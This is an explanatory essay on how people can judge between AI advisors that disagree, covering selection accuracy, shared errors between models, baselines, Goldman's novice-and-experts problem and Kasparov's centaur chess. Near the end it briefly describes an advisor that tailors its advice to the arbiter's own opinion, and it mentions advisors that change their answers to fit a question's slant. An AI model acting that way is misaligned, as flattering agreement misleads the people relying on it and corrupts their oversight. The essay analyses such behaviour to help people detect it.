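# Judging between AI advisors that disagree: subject expertise or a separate skill?

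## What an arbiter does and how much the choice can matter

An arbiter decides what to do when several AI systems answer the same question differently. This is now part of ordinary office work, because software companies sell products that send one request to several models at once. It also matters for overseeing AI, where people may have to judge between systems that know more than they do. Researchers disagree about what makes a person good at it. It could be knowledge of the subject or a separate skill in judging advisors, and a fixed procedure might do better than any person.

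Microsoft's Researcher, an AI agent that writes research reports inside the company's Copilot assistant, is a typical case. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, announced a feature called Council, which runs one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI on the same request. Each model writes a complete report. A third model, the judge, then summarises where the reports agree and where they diverge, including differences "in magnitude, framing, or interpretation". According to Microsoft's help page, the user then compares the reports and either chooses one or combines them. If a manager asks whether a supplier can meet next year's orders and the reports reach opposite conclusions, the summary will show the conflict, but the manager still has to settle it.

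Programmers face the same problem. GitHub's *Pick your agent* describes how a developer can assign the coding agents Copilot, Claude and Codex to one task and compare their solutions, which the agents submit as draft changes for a person to review.

### Terms

An advisor is an AI system that proposes an answer but does not decide. In older studies, the advisor may be a simpler program or a person. The arbiter is the person who decides what to do when advisors disagree. In Council, the two report-writing models are advisors and the user is the arbiter. The judge model is best counted as another advisor, since its summary may sway the user but is not binding.

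Domain expertise is the ability to answer questions in the subject without advisors. Selection accuracy is how often the arbiter picks the right advisor when the advisors disagree and one of them is right. If two advisors disagree on 50 questions, one or the other is right on 40 of them, and the arbiter picks the right one on 30 of those 40, selection accuracy is 75 percent.

Arbitration skill is the ability to decide well between conflicting advisors, beyond what one's own ability in the subject predicts. Subject expertise produces some selection accuracy by itself. A tax lawyer could ignore the advisors' reasoning and, whenever two of them disagree on a yes/no question, side with the one that matches the lawyer's own answer. If the lawyer would get 70 percent of the disputed questions right unaided, selection accuracy would also be 70 percent, without any arbitration skill. If the lawyer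 instead picks the right advisor 80 percent of the time, the extra ten points need another explanation, perhaps that the lawyer notices weak arguments or remembers which advisor tends to get such questions wrong. The comparison has to use the lawyer's unaided score on the disputed questions, because they are probably harder than the rest.

### Disagreements over facts, estimates and aims

Some disagreements have one right answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked language models for past closing values of the S&P 500 share index, the scores of old basketball games and winning lottery numbers. When two models give different scores for the same game, at least one is wrong. Selection accuracy is a suitable measure for such disagreements because the answers can be checked against a record.

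When advisors give numerical estimates, the arbiter can average them instead of choosing one. If one advisor forecasts sales of 80, another forecasts 110, and the true figure turns out to be 100, the average of 95 is closer than either. Averaging works here because the two errors lie on opposite sides of the truth. Had the forecasts been 110 and 120, the average of 115 would have been closer than 120 but not as close as 110. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) compared marks from GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen models on about a thousand student answers, with a cut-off of 3 points. GPT alone put 154 answers on the wrong side of the cut-off and the three models pooled put 156 there, so pooling gained nothing. One reason is that all three models made the same mistake on 89 answers.

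Advisors can also agree on the evidence and differ about what to do with it. *Decide, Ask, or Defer (2026)* gave Qwen, Gemini and GPT models matching sets of incomplete clinical evidence and let each one decide, ask for more information or defer to someone else. Gemini and GPT chose different actions in 33.5 percent of cases, and Qwen and GPT in 61.5 percent. Some of this disagreement may come from different readings of the evidence, but some of it is about how much risk is acceptable before acting, which no answer key can settle. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, similarly distinguish predictions that later prove right or wrong from opinions on social issues, where people may care more about fitting in with a norm than about being correct. In disputes over aims, selection accuracy has no meaning until someone defines a good outcome. Real reports often mix all these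 kinds of disagreement, and an arbiter who treats a difference in aims as a factual error will look for evidence that does not exist.

### How much a good choice can add

Yes/no questions make the stakes easy to calculate. Suppose two advisors are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one tells nothing about whether the other is mistaken. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. They split in the remaining 32 percent. An arbiter who accepts the answer when the advisors agree, and chooses between them when they split, will have

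accuracy = 0.64 + 0.32q,

where q is selection accuracy. Tossing a coin (q = 0.5) gives 0.80, the same as following either advisor throughout. An arbiter with q = 0.75 reaches 0.88, and a perfect one reaches 0.96. Each ten points of selection accuracy is worth 3.2 points of final accuracy, because the choice only matters in the third of cases where the advisors differ.

It is generous to assume that the advisors' errors are independent. In a shared error, both advisors give the same wrong answer. If shared errors rise from 4 to 12 percent of cases while each advisor's accuracy stays at 80 percent, the advisors disagree in only 16 percent of cases, and the formula becomes 0.72 + 0.16q. A perfect arbiter then reaches 0.88, which an arbiter with q = 0.75 could reach when errors were independent. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. An agreed answer is right 94 percent of the time with independent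 errors (64 cases out of 68), but 86 percent of the time with 12 percent shared error (72 out of 84).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the advisors' error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

both wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

For two advisors with 20 percent error, the shared error rate is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so a shared error rate of 12 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how many errors the advisors share. They could share anything from none, which would let a perfect arbiter score 100 percent, to all of them, in which case they never disagree and the arbiter has nothing to do.

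The correlations measured among current models fall well inside that range. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 between the answers of open-weight models judging false claims. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average of 0.46 among 15 models on a mixture of standard tests. At that correlation, two advisors who are each right 80 percent of the time would both be wrong on about 11 percent of questions, so the 12 percent example is close to what an arbiter may face. Gorbett and colleagues also found that choosing advisors from different companies helps little. In one comparison, which used the models' internal activations instead of their text, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent.

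When a question has more than two possible answers, two advisors who are both wrong may still disagree, which can warn the arbiter. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on a set of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. The more accurate the models, the more their wrong answers coincided.

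An arbiter that picks one of its advisors' answers will be wrong whenever all of them are wrong. Chen states that, for any number of advisors, the arbiter's accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the rate at which they all fail together. On the mixture of standard tests, the best of the 15 models scored 92.3 percent and a perfect chooser would have scored 96.7. On a harder test the figures were 85.0 and 97.0, so a good arbiter could improve much more on the best model.

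A person can exceed this ceiling only by giving an answer that none of the advisors proposed. On a yes/no question, that means rejecting an answer they all agree on. When there are more options, it can also mean rejecting several conflicting answers. The person therefore needs a source of knowledge besides the advisors' answers, most obviously domain expertise. But an arbiter needs a very good reason to overrule an agreed answer that has a 94 percent chance of being right.

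### Advisors of unequal quality

Real advisors are seldom equally good. If one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, again with independent errors, they disagree in 34 of every 100 cases on average. The better advisor is right in 27 of those and the weaker one in 7, so someone who always follows the better advisor has a selection accuracy of 79 percent without evaluating any arguments. An arbiter must exceed 79 percent to add anything. An arbiter with q = 0.75, who raised accuracy by eight points when the advisors were equal, now reaches an overall accuracy of 88.5 percent, compared with 90 percent from always following the better advisor.

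Shared errors further raise the standard an arbiter must meet, because they remove cases in which the weaker advisor could have corrected the stronger. The table gives the results for four pairs, in percent.

| Accuracy of the two advisors | Both wrong | Split | Result at q = 50 | Result at q = 75 | Result at q = 100 | q needed to match the better advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 80, independent errors | 4 | 32 | 80 | 88 | 96 | 50 |
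| 80 and 80, more shared error | 12 | 16 | 80 | 84 | 88 | 50 |
| 90 and 70, independent errors | 3 | 34 | 80 | 88.5 | 97 | 79 |
| 90 and 70, more shared error | 6 | 28 | 80 | 87 | 94 | 86 |

In a real example, Davidson and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash with GPT 5.4, both from before the current generation of models, on recall of the market, basketball and lottery facts. Averaged over the three subjects, the models disagreed and one of them was right on 23 percent of questions, and GPT 5.4, the weaker model on this task, was right in 15 percent of those disputes, so always following Gemini would have settled 85 percent of them correctly.

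The average hides a large difference between subjects. On basketball scores, the models split in this way on 37 percent of questions, but GPT was right in under 7 percent of the splits, so even a perfect arbiter would have gained only about 2.5 points over Gemini alone. On share-index values, they split on 15 percent of questions, but GPT was right in a quarter of these, so a perfect arbiter would have gained nearly 4 points. How much an arbiter can contribute depends on how often the weaker advisor is right when the stronger one is wrong, and the overall rate of disagreement is a poor guide to that.

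### What to compare an arbiter with

An arbiter's final accuracy means little without knowing how accurate the decisions would have been otherwise. One necessary comparison is with the best single advisor. As the unequal pair shows, an arbiter can choose correctly in three disputes out of four and still be less accurate than that advisor alone. This standard is demanding because researchers usually identify the best advisor after grading the answers, while a person at work has to guess which one it is.

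Which advisor is best may also depend on the topic. Suppose half of a firm's questions concern tax and half concern contracts. Advisor A is right on 95 percent of the tax questions and 85 percent of the contract questions, for an overall score of 90 percent. Advisor B is right on 50 percent of the tax questions and 90 percent of the contract questions, for an overall score of 70 percent. Someone who follows A on tax and B on contracts is right 92.5 percent of the time, more often than either advisor. To do this, they need to know only each advisor's track record on each topic.

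That policy is already a simple combination rule, a fixed procedure that turns several answers into one. Votes, averages and trained models are the usual examples, and an arbiter who cannot beat such a rule is not worth using. These rules can differ considerably in accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 percent correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 reached only 84.3 percent, because models that erred on a question mostly picked the same wrong option. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. An arbiter scoring 87 percent would have beaten the vote but lost to the best model, so a study that compared it only with the vote would have made it look useful.

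The remaining comparison is with the arbiter's answers without advice. This shows whether the advisors helped, and it measures the domain expertise that must be subtracted to isolate arbitration skill. Experimenters often ask for an answer, show the advice, and then ask for a final decision, as Tsuchiya and Baba did in their experiments with panels of AIs.

On its own, though, this comparison can make people who work with AI look better than they are. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) separates augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on human–AI work, found augmentation but not synergy on average. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the subset of results that also measured the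 AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Whether the combination looks beneficial therefore depends on the baseline. Results varied widely between experiments, and they concern people working with an AI system, which is a simpler situation than choosing among several.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) turns these baselines into a scale, with the better single source at 0 and a perfect chooser at 1. The scale also works for a choice between two advisors. If the 90 and 70 percent advisors make independent errors, it runs from 90 to 97 percent accuracy. An arbiter who reaches 93 percent has captured about 43 percent of the possible gain, and one who reaches 88.5 percent has a negative score. The study assumes independent errors when it calculates the perfect chooser's accuracy, so no arbiter can score 1 if the advisors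 tend to make the same errors.

### Three views

One view is that the arbiter must know the subject, because someone who could not have answered the question cannot reliably tell which advisor answered it correctly. A second is that judging between advisors is a separate skill, so someone with modest knowledge of the subject but a good sense of when to trust each advisor may choose better than an expert. A third is that people should not choose case by case, because a fixed rule for combining the advisors' answers will usually do as well or better.

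## The view that the arbiter must know the subject

The case for domain expertise is that an arbiter who picks the right advisor for a good reason has to recognise the right answer, which seems to take the same knowledge as producing it. An accountant who can see which of two tax calculations is correct knows the rules and could have done the calculation alone. Someone who doesn't know the rules can pick correctly only by luck or by relying on signs such as a confident tone, which wrong answers can have too.

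Domain expertise seems even more necessary when both advisors are wrong. Suppose a houseplant's leaves turn yellow and its owner asks two advisors which of two fertilisers to buy. Each recommends a different one and explains why. Someone who knows plants would ask how often the owner waters it, because overwatering also turns leaves yellow and fertiliser will not fix that. An owner who doesn't know this will keep comparing fertilisers, even though the question was wrong and neither answer is worth choosing.

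In the strict version of this argument, arbitration is not a separate skill, because arbiters will choose the right advisor only as often as they would answer the disputed questions correctly themselves. The looser version is only that people who know the subject choose better on average, which leaves room for other abilities to matter too.

### Rival experts in court

Courts faced this problem long before AI. In 1901 Learned Hand, later a prominent American judge, asked how jurors could decide between expert witnesses whose statements rest on experience the jurors lack. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (Hans and Saks 2018) quotes his point that courts need experts "just because" jurors "are incompetent for such a task". *Expert Evidence* (Saks 2023) reprints his conclusion that only people with the specialised experience could form a competent tribunal.

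The legal scholar Scott Brewer developed the argument in 1998. According to *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018), Brewer considered whether a nonexpert could choose between experts by second-guessing them directly, looking for general errors in reasoning, judging their manner, or comparing their credentials. None worked well enough, because most errors are too subtle for a layperson to notice, a persuasive manner has no particular connection to truth, and opposing witnesses often have similar credentials. Brewer concluded that when sincere experts with roughly equal credentials disagree, a nonexpert will on average do no better than a coin toss.

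Studies of judges give this pessimism some support. Dillon describes a survey of 400 American state judges in which 88 percent called falsifiability (whether a test could prove a theory wrong) a useful guide to scientific evidence, but only 6 percent clearly understood the idea. The figures for error rates were 91 and 4 percent. In a separate experiment, researchers varied the soundness of the study behind an expert's testimony, and this made no significant difference to whether judges would admit the testimony. These results suggest that people without scientific training miss differences that matter, but they are weaker evidence about how much better a trained person would do.

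### Goldman's novice and two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its standard form in *Experts* (2001). He imagines a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinions about the subject firm enough to judge them by. A scientist can assess a colleague's claims by comparing them with what the scientist already believes, but the novice has nothing to compare them with. Goldman asks whether the novice can ever have good reason to trust one expert more than the other.

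The answer depends partly on which of the experts' statements the novice can check. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. A doctor's claim that a scan rules out a tumour is esoteric to most patients, while the claim that the patient had the scan on Tuesday is exoteric. A statement can change category over time. In 2000, few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. A novice can therefore discover afterwards that an expert was right about something the novice could not have worked out.

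Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge between experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, interests and biases, and track records. Some of these are more reliable than others when the experts are AI systems.

**Arguments.** A novice can seldom follow an expert's argument to its conclusion, because too many of the premises are esoteric, but can watch how the debate goes. If expert A answers every point B makes and B never answers A's, that is some evidence that A knows more. Goldman thinks quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, since coached witnesses can give them too. From AI advisors they are almost no evidence, because a language model can write a fluent rebuttal for either side in seconds. They may even do harm. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that chatbots' displays of step-by-step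 reasoning encourage people to see the chatbots as more knowledgeable and to defer to them.

A layperson can still check some parts of an AI's argument, such as whether a cited court case exists, whether a column of figures adds up, and whether the conclusion contradicts the introduction. An advisor that fails such a check deserves less trust, though its answer may still be right. Debate experiments have tested whether laypeople can learn more than this by hearing AIs argue.

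**Agreement.** Goldman uses probability to show when a second opinion counts. Let X and Y stand for two advisors each asserting a claim H. The strength of their joint evidence is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The last bracket measures what Y adds. If Y is as likely to repeat X's mistakes as X's correct answers, the bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman calls such an advisor a non-discriminating reflector. If X and Y are each right on 80 percent of yes/no questions and their errors are independent, the bracket is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If instead they are both wrong on 12 of every 100 questions, Y agrees with X on 72 of the 80 that X gets right and 12 of the 20 that X gets wrong, so the bracket falls to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

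Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption, though Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea. Anyone with an answer key can measure how often AI advisors make errors together. Models trained on overlapping text do so often enough that their agreement is weaker evidence, and letting one advisor read another's answer could make shared errors more common. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) tested how models respond when told that a group of experts or other models had all given the same answer, which was right only half the time. The models gave more weight to human experts than to other models. An arbiter should therefore collect the advisors' answers separately and not tell them what other people think.

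**Credentials.** AI systems hold no degrees or licences. The nearest equivalent is a score on a professional exam, but this is a track record on exam questions, while a doctor's licence also reflects supervised practice. Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI can be an authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) contrasts definitions that require an authority to have beliefs and give reasons with functional definitions, which require it to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. A functional authority is enough for an arbiter who only wants the right answer, but the arbiter needs some other way to find out which advisor is reliable.

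**Interests.** Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. An AI advisor collects no fee, but the company behind it may have a stake in the answer, for instance when someone asks which software to buy. Knowing this helps the user choose between advisors only if their interests differ. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do when all the experts may be biased. Someone whose advisors all come from companies selling AI faces the same problem. The user can at least test for one bias by starting a new conversation and asking the same question, worded with the opposite slant. If the advice changes to fit the wording, it is poor evidence about the subject.

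Goldman thought an advisor's track record might be the novice's best evidence, and it is also the evidence that carries over best to AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* gives the example of a washing machine that predicts how long a wash will take. Its owner can compare the predictions with the actual times and learn how far to trust them, without knowing how the machine works. A chatbot's answers are seldom so easy to check, but the user can test each advisor on questions with known answers. Goldman noted that jurors have no opportunity to look up the records of the witnesses before them, whereas a person with two AI advisors could compile a record in an afternoon.

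That record can still mislead. The models may have seen the test answers in training, and a new version may behave differently from the one tested. The test questions also have to resemble the question at hand, and it may take domain expertise to tell whether they do. In the comparison by Davidson and colleagues, GPT's record against Gemini on basketball scores would have been a poor guide to its record on share-index values.

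### When checking is easier than solving

For some tasks, recognising a right answer does not take the same knowledge as producing it. Suppose one advisor says that 8,051 is 83 × 97 and another says that it is 89 × 91. Finding the factors by hand could take a while, but multiplying each pair shows that the first advisor is right, since the second product is 8,099. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, yet anyone can check a completed grid by making sure that it keeps the printed numbers and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Such checks can also show that both advisors are wrong, which counts against the claim that only someone who could solve the problem would notice.

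Even in these tasks, an answer can be hard to check. If both advisors say that a sudoku has no solution, the arbiter has no completed grid to check and may have to search for a solution.

Diagnosis is usually harder to check. Suppose one advisor says that a sore throat is bacterial and recommends antibiotics, while the other says that it is viral and will pass. If the patient takes the antibiotics and recovers, the recovery doesn't show which advisor was right, because most sore throats get better without treatment. Goldman allows for this by requiring that treated cases recover faster than untreated ones, but one patient cannot provide that comparison. Levy (2024) makes a similar point about cars in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. New brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. A laboratory test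 might settle the diagnosis, but someone has to know which test to order and how often it gives the wrong result.

A strategic plan is even harder to judge. If one advisor tells a firm to enter a new market now and another says to wait two years, the firm will only see the results of the plan it follows. Strong sales after an early start would not prove that waiting was worse. An experienced manager cannot verify the whole plan either, but may notice that it relies on hiring forty engineers in a month. Domain expertise is most useful in cases like this, because the available checks are partial and it takes knowledge to think of them.

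An arbiter can sometimes make a question easier to check by asking for a different kind of answer. For example, the arbiter can ask each of two advisors for an input that makes a program fail, rather than asking whether the program is correct. Anyone who can run the program and knows what the output should be can then check whether the input makes it fail. If neither advisor finds such an input, the program may still be faulty.

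### Later answers to Goldman

Levy argues that using Goldman's evidence well itself takes expertise, which novices lack. They cannot tell whether agreement between scientists is properly independent without knowing how far people in that field should rely on each other's work. Nor can they tell whether funding has distorted research without judging whether a company grant is more corrupting than a public one. Levy compares novices who make these judgements to experts who pronounce on fields outside their own. Levy says people mostly extend the trust they already have, from a university to its graduates or from a journal to its authors, so someone who trusts the wrong institutions will apply the same tests and be misled.

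Levy's argument against using track records is weaker for AI advisors. Levy says that if novices could easily read a record, it would already have settled the dispute. That is plausible for long public controversies such as climate change, but two models can disagree about a question nobody has asked before, and often nobody has yet compared their records on that kind of question. Levy also concedes in a footnote that choosing between answers arguably takes less expertise than answering from scratch, since the arbiter can build on whatever the experts agree about. Relying on that agreement is risky with AI advisors, because they may share an error.

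Others accept that the decision needs expertise but deny that one person must have all of it. Dillon proposes an office of scientists within the American federal courts, so that the court as an institution would have the knowledge its judges lack. A hospital could let a manager settle simple conflicts between AI advisors and refer the rest to specialists, but the manager may need some medical knowledge to recognise which conflicts are simple.

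Recognised experts in a subject can also be wrong together, which is a more awkward objection to this view. Saks describes how American courts handled voiceprints, a technique for identifying speakers from recordings. Judges always admitted the evidence when they asked only voiceprint examiners whether the relevant field accepted the technique, and always excluded it when they also consulted acoustic engineers, linguists and statisticians. Arson investigators relied for decades on nearly two dozen supposed signs of a deliberate fire, until tests showed that these could not distinguish arson from accident. An investigator of that period would probably have sided with any AI advisor that repeated the textbook, and advisors trained on the textbooks would probably all have done so. If domain expertise means the ability to answer correctly, these cases do not refute the view, but they do show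 that a job title is weak evidence of expertise.

This view also raises the question of which subject the arbiter must know. Thomas Grundmann, in an essay also titled *Experts*, points out that knowing who the experts are in a field is a specific kind of expertise. Someone who knows where particular AI models tend to fail has knowledge that a good doctor or lawyer may lack.

### What would refute the view

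Experts may choose better than novices partly because they have more practice at weighing advice, so a gap between the two groups would not establish the strict version of the view. A better test would first measure how well people choose when they see only the disputed answers, because choosing between two answers is easier than answering the original question. Someone who knows the answer to 40 percent of four-option questions and guesses the rest would average 55 percent unaided. If the advisors narrow the choice to two options, one of them right, the same person would average 70 percent without judging the advisors.

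The experimenters could then show the same people, or a similar group, the advisors' arguments or records. If people chose the correct advisor much more often than with the answers alone, on questions with no quick way to check the answer, the strict version would be false. The looser version would be doubtful if people who knew little about the subject regularly chose as well as experts did. Studies of clinicians using AI advice resemble this second test, although most involve a single advisor.

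A test of whether only experts can see that both advisors are wrong would need some questions that neither advisor answers correctly and others built on a false assumption. To do as well as experts, novices would have to reject both answers to these questions as often as experts do, and accept good answers to other questions as often. Without the second condition, someone who distrusts all advice would pass.

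## The view that judging between advisors is a skill of its own

On the second view, knowing a subject and using advisors well are different abilities, so the person who knows the most is not always the best judge of advice. Supporters usually cite chess first, because some events let players consult engines, which are programs that evaluate positions and propose moves.

### Kasparov's claim

The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov argued for this view in a 2010 essay in the *New York Review of Books*. Two amateurs with three computers had won a 2005 tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov thought the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their machines to look deeply into positions had outweighed the grandmasters' better understanding of chess. He wrote that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

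A match in 1998 had already suggested something similar. Kasparov had beaten Veselin Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. A month later they played again with a PC each and drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are weak evidence, but his reasoning applies whenever an advisor gives everyone the same ability, because having that ability oneself is then no longer an advantage. It doesn't follow that skill with advisors then decides the result, since Kasparov also wrote that the players could now concentrate on strategy and that creativity mattered even more, and both are part of knowing chess.

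Kasparov's 2017 book *Deep Thinking* repeats the formula. Collins writes in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* that the book also predicts machines will be better than humans at chess for the rest of history, so the claim is about what a person can add to a machine. In *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (Conversations with Tyler, 2017), Kasparov called himself a very good player but not a very good operator, meaning someone who works with engines. He said a great operator need not be a very strong player. But the operator he would bet on was still "a decent chess player", so he thought the job took some knowledge of the game.

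He later told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that he was sure the formula held in every field where people work with machines, but one tournament is not enough evidence for a claim that broad. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* gives the claim some support. It found that the ability to work with an AI is only moderately correlated with the ability to solve problems alone, though working with one AI is not the same as choosing between several.

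The word "process" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a personal knack or a method that anyone could follow from written instructions. If it is a method, an organisation could gain more by writing good instructions than by searching for gifted arbiters. Kasparov leans towards something people can learn. He thinks "talent" is misunderstood, and compares studying one's own decisions to running a smarter program on the same computer.

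### What the skill consists of

Anyone who holds this view has to say which abilities make up the skill, because otherwise "skill" is only a label for unexplained success.

One such ability is knowing how each advisor tends to go wrong. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), the winning amateurs say one of their strengths was knowing in detail how each engine judged certain types of position. They also mention the horizon effect, in which an engine that stops calculating after a certain number of moves can miss what happens just beyond that point. Someone who knows these tendencies can distrust an engine in a particular position without being able to out-calculate it. However, the amateurs also credit their extensive opening preparation, which is knowledge of chess.

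Another ability is finding a test whose result depends on which answer is right. Suppose a shop's website is slow, and one advisor blames the database while the other blames large image files. Asking both to explain themselves again will probably produce two plausible explanations. A one-minute test is to load a page without its images. If the page is just as slow, the images are not the problem. The arbiter needs a rough idea of how web pages work to think of this test, but doesn't need to know how to repair a database. The amateurs did something similar when they compared promising lines of play between engines, so that each engine could reveal a flaw in the other's suggestion.

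The arbiter also needs good calibration, a match between confidence and how often one is right. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, a 2024 Oxford study by Jaquiery and Yeung, asked people to date historical events by placing a marker 7, 13 or 21 years wide on a timeline. The average errors were 11, 16 and 19 years respectively, so people who chose narrower markers were closer to the truth. But the narrowest marker reaches only three and a half years either side of its centre, far less than the average error, which suggests overconfidence. Some people may instead have been gambling, since narrow markers earned more points.

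Calibration matters most when the arbiter has a good default, such as siding with the better advisor. In the earlier example, the advisors are right 90 and 70 percent of the time, and the better one is right in 79 percent of the disputes in which only one of them is. Suppose the arbiter overrules the better advisor in 20 out of 100 such disputes, feeling 70 percent sure each time. If that confidence is accurate, 14 of the 20 decisions are right, and the arbiter settles 87 disputes correctly instead of 79. If only 40 percent of the decisions are right, the arbiter gains 8 disputes, loses 12 and finishes with 75. Part of the skill is knowing when to keep the default, which even the well-calibrated arbiter did in 80 of the 100 disputes.

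Finally, the arbiter has to notice when advisors are not independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI judges, models that decide which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts n judges with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

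equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For these three judges, the result is about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about a thousand items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

An arbiter who knows this might look for a different kind of advisor. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models shared few errors with small open-weight models, with an average correlation of 0.07. But independent errors help only when the advisors are accurate enough. A majority vote of six leading and five small models was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

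### Learning who is reliable without an answer key

To use these abilities, the arbiter needs some idea of how good each advisor is. If the advisors can't be tested on questions with known answers, the arbiter can still learn something from how often each one agrees with the arbiter's own first opinion.

On a yes/no question, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the arbiter is right with probability p, the advisor with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

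agreement = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a).

An arbiter who is right 71 percent of the time will agree with an advisor that is 80 percent accurate on 62.6 percent of questions, and with one that is 60 percent accurate on 54.2 percent. The arbiter agrees more often with the better advisor, so agreement is a clue to accuracy.

Jaquiery and Yeung tested whether people pick up this clue, in nine online experiments with 360 participants. People first answered questions with help from two computerised advisors in turn, then chose which one to hear from. In one task, they judged which of two boxes contained more dots and got no feedback on their answers. They chose the 80 percent advisor over the 60 percent one in 57 percent of cases, a small but statistically reliable preference.

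In a harder task, people judged whether a historical event happened before or after a given date, and were right only 59 percent of the time. Without feedback, they showed no clear preference between advisors, choosing the more accurate one 45 percent of the time. When the experimenters gave the correct answers during the learning phase, people chose the more accurate advisor 67 percent of the time.

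The formula helps explain the difference. For someone who is right 59 percent of the time, the gap in agreement between the history advisors is under 4 points, and participants had just 15 questions with each advisor. The better advisor would therefore agree with a participant more often than the worse one did only about half the time. Otherwise the two would tie or the worse advisor would agree more often. In the dots task, with 60 questions per advisor and a gap of 8 points, the better advisor would agree more often about 80 percent of the time. An arbiter who is guessing will agree with any advisor half the time, however good the advisor is. Learning from agreement therefore takes some knowledge of the subject, which supports the domain-expertise view.

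Agreement is a poor sign of accuracy when an advisor shares the arbiter's mistakes or adapts its advice to the arbiter's opinion. If an arbiter is right 71 percent of the time, an advisor that repeats 80 percent of the arbiter's answers, right or wrong, is right only 62.6 percent of the time. Yet it agrees with the arbiter more often than an honest advisor who is right 80 percent of the time. Jaquiery and Yeung offered participants this choice in the dots task, without feedback, and found no consistent preference, as some people always chose the accurate advisor and others always chose the agreeable one. In a history version of the experiment, feedback raised the share of choices going to the accurate advisor from 49 to 83 percent.

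An arbiter with no opinion on the questions can still compare the advisors with one another. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) proved in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that, given enough questions, advisors can be ranked from their answers alone if their errors are independent and most advisors beat chance. In a simple case, there are three advisors, each as accurate when the right answer is yes as when it is no. An advisor with accuracy a has an edge of 2a − 1, which is 0 for someone tossing a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. For any two advisors, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of their edges.

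Suppose A and B agree on 74 percent of questions, A and C on 58 percent, and B and C on 56 percent. The three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so

edge of A = √(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8,

which means that A is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 percent for B and 60 percent for C. This is good support for a separate skill, because the arbiter needs only arithmetic and not a single correct answer. It doesn't work with two advisors, since one agreement rate cannot show which of them is better.

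Shared errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose B and C are near-copies that agree on 95 percent of questions but are each right only 70 percent of the time, while A is right 90 percent of the time and makes independent errors. A will agree with each of the others on 66 percent of questions. The calculation then gives an accuracy of about 97 percent for B and C and about 67 percent for A. Parisi and colleagues show that their method can withstand a small group of advisors pushing a wrong answer together, but here B and C are a majority of the three advisors.

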